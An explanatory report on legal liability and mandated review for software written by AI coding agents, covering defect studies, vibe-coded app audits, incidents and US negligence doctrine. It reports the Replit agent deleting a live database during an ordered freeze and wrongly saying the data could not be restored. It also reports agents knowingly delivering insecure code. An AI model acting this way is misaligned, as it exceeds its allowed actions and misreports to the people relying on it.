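# Liability and mandatory review for AI-generated software

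## Who does what when AI writes the code

Companies now use AI models to write a large part of the software they release. A code-generating model writes or changes software from instructions in ordinary language. A coding agent is a code-generating model that can also run commands, edit files and carry out many steps with little supervision. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and GitHub's Copilot are among the best known. Like software written by people, the resulting software contains mistakes, and some of them injure users, expose private information or cost somebody money.

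Lawmakers can respond to such harm in two main ways. They can make a company pay after its software has hurt someone (liability), or require the company to have the code checked before release (mandated review). They can also use both, or leave the matter to existing law and private contracts. To judge these options, it helps to know who instructs the AI, who reads the code (if anybody does) and who puts it into use.

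### How much released code AI writes

How much code AI writes depends on the company. Google reported in *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), an April statement about its cloud business, that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it. Google trains its own models and sells them to programmers, so it has the means and the motive to generate more of its code with AI than most firms do.

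Figures for the wider industry are lower. DX (2026), which measures software teams' productivity, asked developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code (code accepted into the main version of a product) they believed AI had written. The average for the first quarter of 2026 was 27.4%, up from 22% a quarter earlier, according to a summary on daily.dev (2026), a news site for programmers. These figures are developers' guesses about their own work, and DX plans to compare them with automatic tracking. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, found 42% in its survey, but that includes code AI only helped with. In the same survey, 73% of developers said they use AI on applications for customers, so this code does reach the public.

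Anyone can inspect the code of open-source projects, so researchers can look for traces of agents instead of surveying developers. *Agentic Much?* (2026) studied 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and estimates that 22% to 29% had such traces in February 2026, with most of the adoption between March and October 2025. AI's share of the work is smaller. In the projects that *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) followed, commits (saved sets of changes) attributable to AI rose from 1.6% of activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. The true share is probably higher, because developers can easily commit an agent's code under their own names.

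### The companies and people involved

For example, a firm of twelve people might make an app for rented flats that controls the heating and bills the tenants. The firm sells the app to a landlord company, and the tenants use it on their phones. The firm's developers type very little code and instead tell a coding agent what they want.

The firm is the deployer, meaning the business that uses a code-generating model to make software and then releases it. The tool provider is the company that sells the coding agent, and the model developer is the company that trained the model inside it. Sometimes one company is both, as with Anthropic, which trains the model inside its own agent, Claude Code. Other tool providers rent models from companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI. End users are the people who use the finished software, here the tenants and the landlord company's staff. Harm can also reach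 people outside these groups, such as a visitor who leans on an overheated radiator.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines "deployer" more widely, as any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. By that definition the firm is a deployer of the coding agent, just as a law office is a deployer of the chatbot it uses to draft letters, whether or not either releases anything. The landlord company that runs the finished heating app is not a deployer under the Act, because the app is ordinary code with no AI in it. Questions about defective software depend on who made and released it, so the word needs a narrower sense here. That sense excludes a company that uses an agent only to write scripts for its own accounts department.

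### One change, from instruction to release

Suppose the landlord company wants a page on which tenants can look up their bills.

A developer at the firm instructs the agent by typing a request of a few sentences. The deployer controls this step almost completely, and what the developer leaves out matters as much as what goes in. If the developer does not mention that tenants may see only their own bills, the page will lack that rule unless the agent adds it. More of the human work now happens at this step. The Computing Research Association's *Beyond Code* (2026) describes developers moving away from writing code and towards setting requirements and directing several agents at once.

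An AI coding agent reads the existing files, writes new ones, runs the program, and fixes what fails until the program seems to work. Three companies influence the code it writes. The model developer trained the model, which determined what it tends to write when its instructions don't cover something. The tool provider adds its own standing instructions and decides which commands the agent may run without asking. The deployer chose the tool and its settings.

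Writing the code is also the earliest stage at which people can stop reading it. A programmer who types a line has at least seen it, whereas an agent can produce a thousand lines that nobody at the firm has looked at. LeadDev's *You can’t verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) reports that in a Sonar survey of more than 1,100 developers, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% said they always check it before committing it. Sonar has a commercial interest in finding such a gap, but people seldom understate how careful they are, so the real proportion who always check may well be below 48%.

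**Automated tests.** A test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Most teams have a server run all their tests whenever someone proposes a change. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, cite an earlier study in which over 90% of the GitHub projects examined had set up such a service. The deployer decides which tests exist and whether a failed test blocks the change. But agents write tests too, and an agent that overlooked a rule when writing the code is likely to overlook it when writing the test. For the bills page, the agent writes a test that logs in as a tenant, asks for that tenant's bill and checks that it is correct. All the tests pass, but none of them logs in as one tenant and asks for another's bill.

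**Code review.** The change then becomes a pull request, a proposal to add it to the main version. The pull request shows every altered line, and colleagues comment, ask for corrections and approve it. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which 75% of GitHub projects required this kind of review for all contributions. Reviewers generally finish within hours or a day. The deployer sets the rules for review and can drop them. In a firm of twelve people, the developer who wrote the instruction may also review the change, or nobody may review it.

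Agents have put code review under strain. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a team at Google whose bottleneck moved from writing software to reviewing and integrating it. The changes are also harder to review. *Agentic Much?* reports that agents' contributions are larger than those of humans, and Kamalı and colleagues point to evidence that AI-generated contributions go through more rounds of review. They add that the main difficulty for reviewers has long been understanding the reasons for a change. Reviewers used to be able to ask the colleague who wrote the code, but a colleague who only wrote a three-sentence request may not be able to explain much.

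Some reviewers read the summary and skim the rest, or have a second AI model do the review. Kamalı and colleagues would go further and have reviewers supervise specialised reviewing agents, with people still making the decision at fixed points. In a survey for New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), 62% of technology leaders said that their teams ship AI-generated code without checking it by hand line by line. Those teams may still test the code or read part of it, and New Relic sells software for monitoring programs after release. But the figure does mean that approved code has not necessarily been read in full, so Google's description of its AI-generated code as approved by engineers does not show how much of it they read.

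**Merge.** The approved change joins the main version. The hosting platform enforces the deployer's conditions, typically passing tests and one approval, and the deployer can let changes that meet them merge automatically. The platform also records who approved what and when, which may become evidence. Changes that work separately can break each other at this stage, and CRA lists such failures among the problems of running teams of agents.

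**Deployment** means putting a new version of the software into operation. The firm copies it to its servers, usually with a script, and the bills page is live for every tenant within minutes. If the change also affects the phone app, Apple and Google screen the new version before listing it, but they receive the finished app without its source code.

These steps still slow releases. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raise the output of code much more than they raise releases. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that if AI effort becomes 1% cheaper relative to human effort, firms raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 0.25%. In four large app marketplaces, they found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total use. Human work therefore still limits how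 much code reaches release, although the estimate does not measure whether that work consists of careful reading.

**Later updates.** The firm keeps changing the app for as long as it sells it. Agents can help by picking up a bug report, proposing a correction and sending it through the same steps. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of fixes made after a team merges an agent's work, mentions a trial at the software company Atlassian in which an agent, overseen by people, worked on more than 600 real tasks in one month. Two things about updates matter for liability. The tool provider or the model developer may replace the model between updates, so that the same instruction produces different code in June than in May. And the landlord company, which examined the app before buying it, has little say over what the firm changes afterwards.

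The deployer is the only party involved in all of these steps, which makes it the natural candidate for both liability and a duty to review. But it can control the process without knowing the code, and much of the argument over carelessness concerns that gap.

### Defects, failures and kinds of harm

A defect is a flaw that makes software behave wrongly or unsafely. A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can exploit. A failure occurs when running software behaves wrongly. A defect can remain in a program for years without causing a failure because nobody enters the input that triggers it, and a failure can occur without harming anyone. Product liability laws define "defect" in their own ways, usually in terms of the safety that people may expect.

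Three things go wrong with the heating app.

In **case A**, the bills page goes live without an access check. Each bill's number appears in the page's web address. One tenant changes the number, sees a neighbour's bill, and then collects the addresses of all the other tenants. The missing check was a defect from the day the page was written, and also a vulnerability, but the failure happened only when someone tried another number.

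In **case B**, a developer asked the agent to keep the radiators below a safe temperature but did not specify one. The agent set the limit at 80 degrees Celsius, when 50 would have been right for these flats, and a tenant burned an arm on a radiator. This defect is not a vulnerability because no attacker was involved.

In **case C**, an update changes how the app stores its data, and the agent's script deletes the old billing records before copying them. As soon as the update runs, the landlord company can no longer tell which tenants have paid.

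The harms differ as much as the defects. Case B is an injury to a person. Case A is a data leak, in which the tenants keep their information but someone else gets it too. The consequences range from nothing to a violent former partner finding a tenant's home. Case C is a data loss, in which the owner no longer has the records. It also causes pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. The landlord company pays staff to reconstruct the accounts and never collects some of the rent. Property damage would be a fourth outcome, for example if the app had shut off the heating in January and a frozen pipe had flooded a flat.

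These distinctions can decide whether a claim succeeds. Courts have long treated injury and property damage as the clearest grounds for compensation and have been much more reluctant to compensate pure economic loss. Legal systems disagree on whether wiped records count as damaged property. A firm can therefore owe a great deal in case B and perhaps nothing in case C for the same carelessness.

### Paying afterwards or checking beforehand

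Liability applies after someone is harmed. The tenant in case B asks the firm for compensation, and if the two cannot agree, a court decides. Under a negligence rule, the tenant has to show that the firm failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the tenant only has to show that the product was defective and caused the burn, however careful the firm was. Under either rule, the firm chooses its own precautions. It can add tests, pay someone to read every change, switch to a different agent, or rely on insurance. Liability works poorly when people who are harmed never make a claim or cannot collect compensation. A tenant in case A may not find out that the address leaked, or from where, and a twelve-person firm may be unable to pay for a serious burn.

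Mandatory review applies when software is released, whether or not harm follows. The law might require a firm to have its code read by a qualified person, assessed by an outside body or put through a prescribed set of tests. A firm that skipped the required check would be in breach even if its code were flawless. Mandatory review protects people who would never have sued, but it adds a cost to every release, including the great majority that would have hurt nobody.

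Such a duty must also apply at a particular step in the process. If it applied only to the app's first release, it might catch the defects in cases A and B, provided they were already there, but it would miss the defect in case C, which arrived with an update. If it applied to every merge, it would cover all three cases, but it would also cover trivial changes such as spelling corrections, and the firm might have to satisfy it many times a day. Lawmakers would then need to say which changes are large or dangerous enough to count, and whether someone who approves a change after reading only the agent's summary has reviewed it.

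## How often AI-written code is defective and what harm follows

One argument for treating AI-written software as a special danger is that it contains more mistakes than software written by people. Researchers have tested this claim in two ways, neither of which measures harm. Those who compare code from models and people on the same small task usually find more security problems in the models' code. In studies of changes to real projects, though, agents' work mostly looks no worse than people's, and sometimes looks better.

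### The same function written by people and by models

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compares 507,044 functions, which are short pieces of a program that each do one job, with AI-written versions of the same functions. Programmers wrote the originals in Python or Java for 16,928 open-source projects. ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 model of April 2023), DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder each wrote a version of every function from its short written description. The researchers checked the originals and the AI versions with static analysis tools, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it. The table gives the share of functions that received at least one warning.

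| | People | ChatGPT | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, defect warning | 55.5% | 38.7% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| Java, defect warning | 34.3% | 35.3% | 69.9% | 27.2% |
| Python, security warning | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java, security warning | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |

Whether AI or people do better on ordinary defects depends on the model and the language. ChatGPT did better than people in Python, and Qwen did in Java. Every model did worse than people on security in both languages, although Qwen's Python was very close.

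Many of these warnings have little to do with failures. Almost half of the warnings about human Python code came from one rule against using parts of an object that its author marked as internal, which open-source programmers often do on purpose. The models' most common faults included unused function inputs. The security warnings look more serious. In Python, the tools found 13,419 places in ChatGPT's code that might let an attacker run commands on the computer, compared with 2,243 in the human code.

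The comparison also favours the human programmers. Their functions came from popular projects, whose maintainers had time to correct them, while the models wrote each function once and, unlike today's agents, did not run it or fix any failures. The models are also two or three years old.

The best-known figure comes from 2021, when Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot write 1,689 programs for 89 situations in which a security mistake was easy to make. About 40% of the programs were vulnerable. Later models have failed at similar rates. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports tests by Wessling in which 45% of AI-written samples failed, and newer or larger models did no better. Such tests use tasks chosen for their security risk, so a 45% failure rate does not mean that 45% of ordinary AI-written code is insecure.

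*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025), extended in 2026, covers 126 studies published between January 2020 and June 2026. The studies most often report functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing, and stability bugs, such as crashes, though that ranking partly reflects what researchers chose to look for. The survey also describes a poll of 34 practitioners and researchers, who found most of the bugs easy to spot. They had more trouble with bugs that came from misunderstanding the request or missing an unusual case, and they said that people make these mistakes too. Eight of the 20 developers interviewed for *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) thought that many faults in AI-written code resemble human ones, though almost all had also seen bugs peculiar to AI.

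### Changes that agents made to real projects

Laboratory tests show what models can produce, but *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) points out that they are less informative about the code agents write in projects where it has to pass review and then last for months. To study that code, researchers search the histories of open-source projects, which record every change.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests from five agents with 2,275 from people, all in popular Python projects. To find bugs, they looked for later commits whose messages contained words such as "fix" or "crash" and traced the corrected lines back to the change that introduced them. They divided each project's use of agents into four equal periods. Agents' pull requests introduced bugs less often than people's in every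 period, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last, and even then it was tiny.

Other measures give mostly similar results. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* compares how often projects undo commits by agents and by people. Projects undid 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of those by people in the same projects. For Aider, another agent, the rates were 0.17% for the agent and 0.90% for people. OpenHands had a higher rate than people, at 1.38% against 1.03%. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) counts potential breaking changes, which alter something that other code relies on. They appeared in 3.45% of 23,333 agent patches and 7.40% of 36,991 human ones.

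Studies that follow code after merging are less favourable to agents. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reviews these studies and attributes their conflicting results to researchers' choices of what to measure. Popescu and colleagues found that projects keep human code unchanged somewhat more often than agents' code. According to *Who Finishes the Job?*, Rahman and Shihab found that developers modify agents' code less often than human code, but that a larger share of those modifications are corrections. Another study in the review found that agents' code lasts about as long as human code but needs corrections at about 1.5 times the rate. So agents' code may well need more repair even where it does not introduce more bugs by the usual count.

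The comparisons may make the agents look better than they are. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers mostly give agents repetitive, well-structured tasks, which offer fewer chances for error. They also studied only merged work, and projects had rejected 2,135 of the 9,428 agent pull requests in their data. They therefore measured the agents' code after the projects had filtered it, and how much of that filtering reviewers do is a separate question.

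Another problem is that some code counted as human was written by AI, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* combined several methods to attribute commits to Claude Code. Searching for the agent's account name found only 3.3% of those commits, so researchers who rely on one trace may count much of an agent's work as human.

Project histories also leave out mistakes that agents correct before committing their code. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined the session records of a program written wholly by AI. In 15 of 105 episodes of code writing, the agent made and corrected an error before committing. Most of these errors were in the tests, and four were in the program itself. Nobody seems to have a comparable figure for people, who also fix mistakes before anyone sees them. Self-correction by agents may explain part of the gap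 between laboratory and field results.

Another large field study, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), ran static analysis on the code before and after 302,579 AI commits in 6,299 projects, but did not compare them with human commits. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Nearly nine in ten of the problems were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. About 0.5% of commits introduced a likely error in how the program runs, and 1.7% introduced a security problem. The commits fixed slightly more existing code smells than they added, but added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 warnings by hand and judged about 86% to be real.

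### Applications built almost wholly with AI

Popular open-source projects have maintainers who can refuse a bad change, but many new applications have nobody in that role. In "vibe coding", a person describes an application in ordinary language and accepts what an AI agent builds, often without ever looking at the code.

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 open-source applications in which an AI had made the first commit and written at least 90% of the code. All were built with Claude Code or Lovable, a website that turns descriptions into working applications. The median project took about eight days from first commit to last. The researchers audited a random sample of 200 of the 984 web applications that were live on the internet. AI auditors searched the code and sent harmless test requests to the live sites. Two researchers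 then separately examined each suspected vulnerability and counted only those that both judged exploitable.

The 200 applications had 1,186 vulnerabilities in total, and 182 of the applications had at least one. About two thirds of the vulnerabilities were rated high or critical. The most widespread type, found in 64% of the applications, was broken access control, which lets one tenant read another's bill in the heating app. More than half of the vulnerabilities arose because the agent left out a protection that the user had not asked for. In one application, the agent left a note to add a password check to the login page later. The check was never added, so anyone who typed a registered email address could log in.

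The audit has no comparison group of sites built without AI either. Sites that amateurs build by hand in eight days might do as badly. The figures are also weak evidence about firms with testers and security staff.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether newer models would repeat the mistakes. They took 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the mistake, and asked an agent for the same feature. When the request was short and non-expert, the vulnerability came back in 39.5% of runs with the weakest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, 25.7% with the middle version, and 26.2% with the strongest.

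The instructions mattered more. Adding to the request that the code should be ready for production lowered the rate to 11.0%, and giving the agent a set of reusable security instructions lowered it to 11.9%. Detailed technical instructions raised the rate to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed them literally and left out protections they did not mention. In about a fifth of the runs that produced insecure code, the agent acknowledged the risk in its output but delivered the code anyway.

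These rates are not comparable with Copilot's 40% in 2021 because the 70 cases are all mistakes that an AI had already made, and the tasks involve whole applications instead of short programs.

### Fewer defects per line, more defects in total

Suppose the developers of the heating app used to write 10,000 lines of code a month with 5 defects per 1,000 lines, or 50 defects in total. With a coding agent, they release 40,000 lines a month with 2 defects per 1,000, or 80 in total. The number of defects has risen by 60% even though the defect rate has fallen by 60%. If the firm can find and fix 40 defects a month, it used to leave 10 unfixed and now leaves 40.

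The total number of defects rises whenever output grows by a larger factor than the defect rate shrinks. Here output grew fourfold and the rate shrank by a factor of 2.5. The total also rises when a firm releases twice as much code of the same quality.

Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted the applications in their audit by size. Applications with up to 5,000 lines had 0.85 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, while those with more than 20,000 had 0.22. But the small applications averaged about 2 vulnerabilities each and the large ones about 12, so the lower rate per line does little to protect a customer whose data is in a large application.

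Liu and colleagues tracked problems introduced by AI commits and found that projects had removed most of them, with 22.7% remaining in the latest version. But AI commits increased so quickly that the number of remaining problems grew from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026.

Rates per line can also exaggerate the difference between AI and human code. In the study by Cotroneo and colleagues, the models wrote much shorter functions than people did for the same jobs. The study's Python figures work out to roughly 7 security warnings per 1,000 lines for people and 20 for ChatGPT, almost three times as many. The difference per function is smaller, with about 9 warnings per 100 functions for people and 14 for ChatGPT.

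More defects do not automatically mean more harm. Harm depends on how many people use the software and what it controls, and static analysis measures neither. Defects in apps that nobody uses cause no harm, and Demirer and colleagues found that AI has brought more new apps to the app marketplaces but no increase in total use.

### Documented incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze in which he had told it to change nothing. The agent also told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

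The lasting loss was therefore small. The incident also differs from those counted in the defect studies. The agent caused the damage by running a command while building the software, so checking the finished code would not have prevented it. Replit, the tool provider, had decided what its agent could access.

Databases behind sites built with Lovable lacked adequate rules about which users may see which rows, so a stranger could read users' data without logging in. A public vulnerability record from 2025, CVE-2025-48757, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Lovable disputes the record, arguing that each customer is responsible for protecting the data in their own application. A court hearing a claim against the business that released the site would also have to decide who should have set the rules.

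Deng and colleagues found a similar case themselves, in which a live platform for healthcare providers exposed a large volume of customer information. Another flaw would have let an attacker take over the server behind the platform. The researchers do not name the platform, give its operator's account of what happened, or report that anyone took the data.

Most documented failures are more ordinary. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting data from websites, the agent Devin added a reference to a variable that did not exist, so one function crashed every time it ran. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later, according to Liu and colleagues. They also found that Copilot had added code to a Microsoft project, data-formulator, that might have let an attacker send commands to a database, and that the code stayed there for several weeks.

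Some failures come from outside the application code. *VibeGuard* (2026) discusses a leak from Claude Code, which Anthropic develops largely with its own tool. The application code was correct, but the settings for packaging the product were wrong, so a review limited to application code would have missed the mistake.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a running count of vulnerabilities in AI-written code, listed 78 published vulnerabilities between May 2025 and 24 March 2026 that its team had traced to AI tools. It rated 43 of them high or critical. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives monthly counts of 6 in January, 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

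The true number is probably higher, since this count too misses agents that leave no trace. But the increase is hard to interpret. Half of the ten latest entries in late March concerned the AI assistant OpenClaw, so some of the growth may come from researchers examining one popular product closely. The laboratory also warns that its results may contain errors. A published vulnerability has been found and reported, but not necessarily exploited.

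### What a regulator could rely on

The evidence is strongest for software that nobody has checked. A regulator could use the audit of the 200 applications to justify requiring a security check before a web application with personal data goes live. People confirmed every vulnerability the audit reported, and the case for the rule does not depend on whether human programmers would have done better. The audit covers only web applications, so it would be weak support for a rule about boiler software, for example.

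There is much less evidence for a rule that would apply only to AI-written code on the grounds that AI makes more mistakes. Field studies do not show that AI-written code has more defects in general. The premise is more plausible for security, since models did worse than people in the laboratory and AI commits added more security problems than they removed, but nobody has shown that the gap remains in the finished products of careful firms. Such a rule would also require identifying AI-written code, and most of it cannot be identified from the usual traces.

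A regulator could also assume that precautions work. In the tests with GPT-5.6, the model reproduced an old vulnerability in 11% of runs with one wording of the request and 46% with another. The tests covered only 70 selected cases, so the exact figures will not carry over to other software. Still, they show that a deployer can reduce the risk with little effort by rewording the request, before anyone reads the code, which matters for any legal standard of reasonable care.

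The studies count warnings, vulnerabilities, corrections and undone commits, but none counts people injured or money lost. The incidents above exposed or deleted data, and nobody reported an injury. Without a figure for harm, a regulator cannot work out whether mandatory review of all AI-written code would prevent enough harm to justify its cost. A duty to report serious software failures, along with how the code was written and checked, would be one way to get that figure.

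## Liability for carelessness

People harmed by defective software can already sue the business that released it for negligence. In California, for example, everyone is responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill, according to *AB 316* (2025), the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI. The rule is the same whether a person or a model wrote the code. Details differ between US states, but a claimant generally has to prove that the firm owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that negligence law compensates that kind of harm.

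### The four elements in cases A, B and C

The duty of care is clearest when someone is physically injured. A removal company that drops a box on a customer's foot is liable for the injury, and would be equally liable to a passer-by who had no contract with it. Farnsworth's *The Economic Loss Rule* uses this example to show that the duty not to injure people exists apart from any contract. So the firm behind the heating app owes a duty to the tenant in case B, who burned an arm on a radiator, and would owe one to a visitor. Case A, where one tenant could read the others' bills, is less settled, because US courts have disagreed about whether a business must protect the people whose data it holds. In case C, where an update wiped the landlord company's billing records, the firm's contract with its customer may rule out any negligence claim.

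A court decides whether the firm breached its duty by comparing its conduct with what a reasonable firm would have done at the time. In *Software as a Profession*, Choi (2020) found no agreement among legal scholars on what that means for programmers. He gives the example of an app that a small company built for the Iowa Democratic Party to report votes in its 2020 caucuses. The developers had less than two months, and nobody independent tested the app, which crashed and misreported counts on caucus night. Critics blamed inexperience and a tight budget. The company's chief executive replied that the app was "basically a calculator" and that the effort had matched the task. The two sides mostly agreed on what the developers had done but disagreed on how much care the job called for.

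In case B, nobody at the firm checked the temperature that the agent had chosen. In case A, neither the instructions nor the tests covered access to other tenants' bills. The firm could hardly call that mistake unforeseeable, since it was the most widespread type in the audit by Deng and colleagues. Case C may be the plainest breach, because running a script that deletes a customer's records without first making a backup is careless whether or not AI wrote the script.

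The claimant also has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. This is an obstacle for claims that rest on a missing review. If reviewers catch half of all defects of some kind, a claimant can't rely on that rate alone to show that a review would probably have caught a particular one. An expert witness can often be more specific. Security reviewers routinely look for missing access checks, so the tenants in case A have a good argument, but a review might well have missed a fault that appears only when two requests arrive at the same instant.

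Delta Air Lines made a stronger allegation of this kind against the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed more than 8 million Windows computers in July 2024. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer first. Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of Georgia cited that allegation when she let Delta try to prove gross negligence, an extreme lack of care, as Stempel (2025) reported in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*.

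In case A the firm could also blame the tenant who collected the addresses. Courts sometimes treat a later wrongdoer's act as breaking the link between the original carelessness and the harm, but the argument is weak when the whole purpose of the missing precaution was to prevent that act.

The remaining element of negligence is damage. The burned tenant can claim medical bills, lost wages and compensation for pain. Most tenants in case A have nothing comparable to claim, because the leak of their address has caused them no loss so far, and a negligence claim without damage fails however careless the firm was. The landlord company in case C has plainly lost money, but purely financial loss is the kind of damage courts are least willing to compensate in negligence.

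### When the only loss is money

American courts call this obstacle the economic loss rule, but they define it differently. In the broadest version, nobody can recover pure economic loss caused by negligence, with a long list of exceptions. Farnsworth, who led the drafting of the American Law Institute's summary of this area of law, prefers a narrower version, under which a person cannot sue in tort (the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence) for pure economic loss caused by carelessness in negotiating or performing a contract.

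Anyone injured by an exploding toaster can sue the seller in tort, but a buyer whose toaster merely fails to toast has to rely on the contract, because the loss is only economic. Damage that a product does only to itself also counts as economic loss. Most software failures likewise cause lost time and money but no injuries, and the person who loses most is usually a customer with a contract.

Farnsworth gives two reasons for the rule. First, buyers can think about a financial risk before they sign, and can negotiate, buy insurance or investigate the seller. Second, without some limit, liability could extend indefinitely. For example, a lorry driver who destroys a bridge would owe money to every restaurant on the far side that lost business.

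Delta's suit against CrowdStrike shows how much difference the rule can make. Delta says the outage cost it more than $500 million. Judge Ellerbe rejected its general arguments against applying the rule because two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have agreed to avoid it, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025). CrowdStrike told FOX 5 Atlanta, in *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*, that the gross negligence claim survived only because Delta had alleged a "confidential relationship" between the companies, which courts rarely recognise in ordinary commercial dealings. CrowdStrike expects the contract to limit any damages to single-digit millions. The ruling decided only what Delta may try to prove, under a Georgia standard that makes early dismissal difficult.

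The landlord company in case C is in a similar position on a smaller scale. It can sue on its contract with the firm, which may cap what the firm owes. It could also argue that the records were its own property, separate from the app, since the rule does not protect a seller whose product damages the buyer's other property. That argument depends on whether the court counts data as property. The reasoning in Delta's case fits the landlord company badly, because an airline can bargain with its software supplier, while a landlord with thirty flats probably clicked "accept" on standard terms without considering the risk.

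Tenants in case A who pay for new locks have also lost only money, but they may have no contract with the firm unless its terms of use count as one. Farnsworth would have courts decide such unusual claims by going back to the reasons for the economic loss rule. Both reasons favour the tenants, because they did not choose the app and the firm knows how many of them there are. A court that follows the broad version of the rule would probably reject the claim. Passengers whose flights Delta and other airlines cancelled also sued CrowdStrike. According to CrowdStrike (2025), a federal court dismissed their suit because federal airline law overrides such state claims, so the economic loss rule did not decide that case.

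### Weighing the cost of care

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand's Second Circuit opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a tug's crew carelessly handled the ropes of a barge carrying flour in New York harbour. The barge broke loose, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in it. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had left the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and the barge sank.

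Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too. He reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. Hand did not assign numbers to these variables. Because the wartime harbour was crowded and tugs were constantly moving the barges, the court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. It reduced the owner's compensation. It did not require an attendant at all times, since the attendant must be able to go ashore sometimes.

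Suppose that a release of the heating app has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss, which is an expected loss of $10,000. A $2,500 review would halve the risk and save $5,000 on average, so skipping it is careless. In the table, one or two of these figures change at a time.

| Situation | Cost of review | Chance of loss | Size of loss | Share of risk removed | Expected saving | Careless to skip? |
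|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $2,500 | 1% | $1 million | half | $5,000 | Yes |
| Smaller loss | $2,500 | 1% | $300,000 | half | $1,500 | No |
| Less effective review | $2,500 | 1% | $1 million | one fifth | $2,000 | No |
| Good tests already run | $2,500 | 0.2% | $1 million | half | $1,000 | No |
| Good tests, but a fault could kill | $2,500 | 0.2% | $10 million | half | $10,000 | Yes |

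The third row implies, awkwardly, that the worse reviewers are at finding defects, the easier it is to excuse a firm for employing none. The fourth row shows that a firm's other precautions count in its favour.

Real cases seldom include such figures, so a jury would have to guess P. Hindsight also distorts the comparison. Choi quotes Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor, who predicted that makers of self-driving cars would almost always lose the cost-benefit argument, because the small improvement that might have prevented an accident looks cheap compared with the accident. In case A, adding the missing access check would have cost almost nothing once somebody knew it was missing, but the firm's real burden was the cost of searching the whole page for mistakes it did not know about.

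Some precautions take little effort even before anyone knows of a mistake. One is asking the agent for production-ready code, a change of wording that worked in the tests by Deng and colleagues. A firm that did not do this would struggle to defend itself under Hand's test.

### Releasing code that nobody has read

A firm that releases unread code might argue that everybody does it, and New Relic's survey suggests that the practice is common. Hand rejected that defence in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their masters missed an evening forecast of worsening weather. Four other tows had taken shelter after hearing a milder forecast that morning. Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, but the court still held the two tugs at fault.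 Hand wrote that some precautions are so necessary that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

Juries can still find an industry's standard practice inadequate. In a column for Communications of the ACM, *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, Choi gives the example of a home inspector who follows the industry's standard checklist. A jury may decide that the checklist itself left out something it should have covered.

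The ruling also helps firms that depart from custom for good reason. Robert C. Martin, author of the programming manual *Clean Code*, wrote in July 2026 that he no longer read any code his agents produced and relied instead on many kinds of tests and quality checks. The programmer and author Mark Seemann had written in March, in the ploeh blog post *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?*, that not knowing the code struck him as fundamentally risky. By October, in *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026), he accepted that reading code had never caught every mistake either, and that a process without it need only do better than people do. He did not think anyone had yet shown that such a process does.

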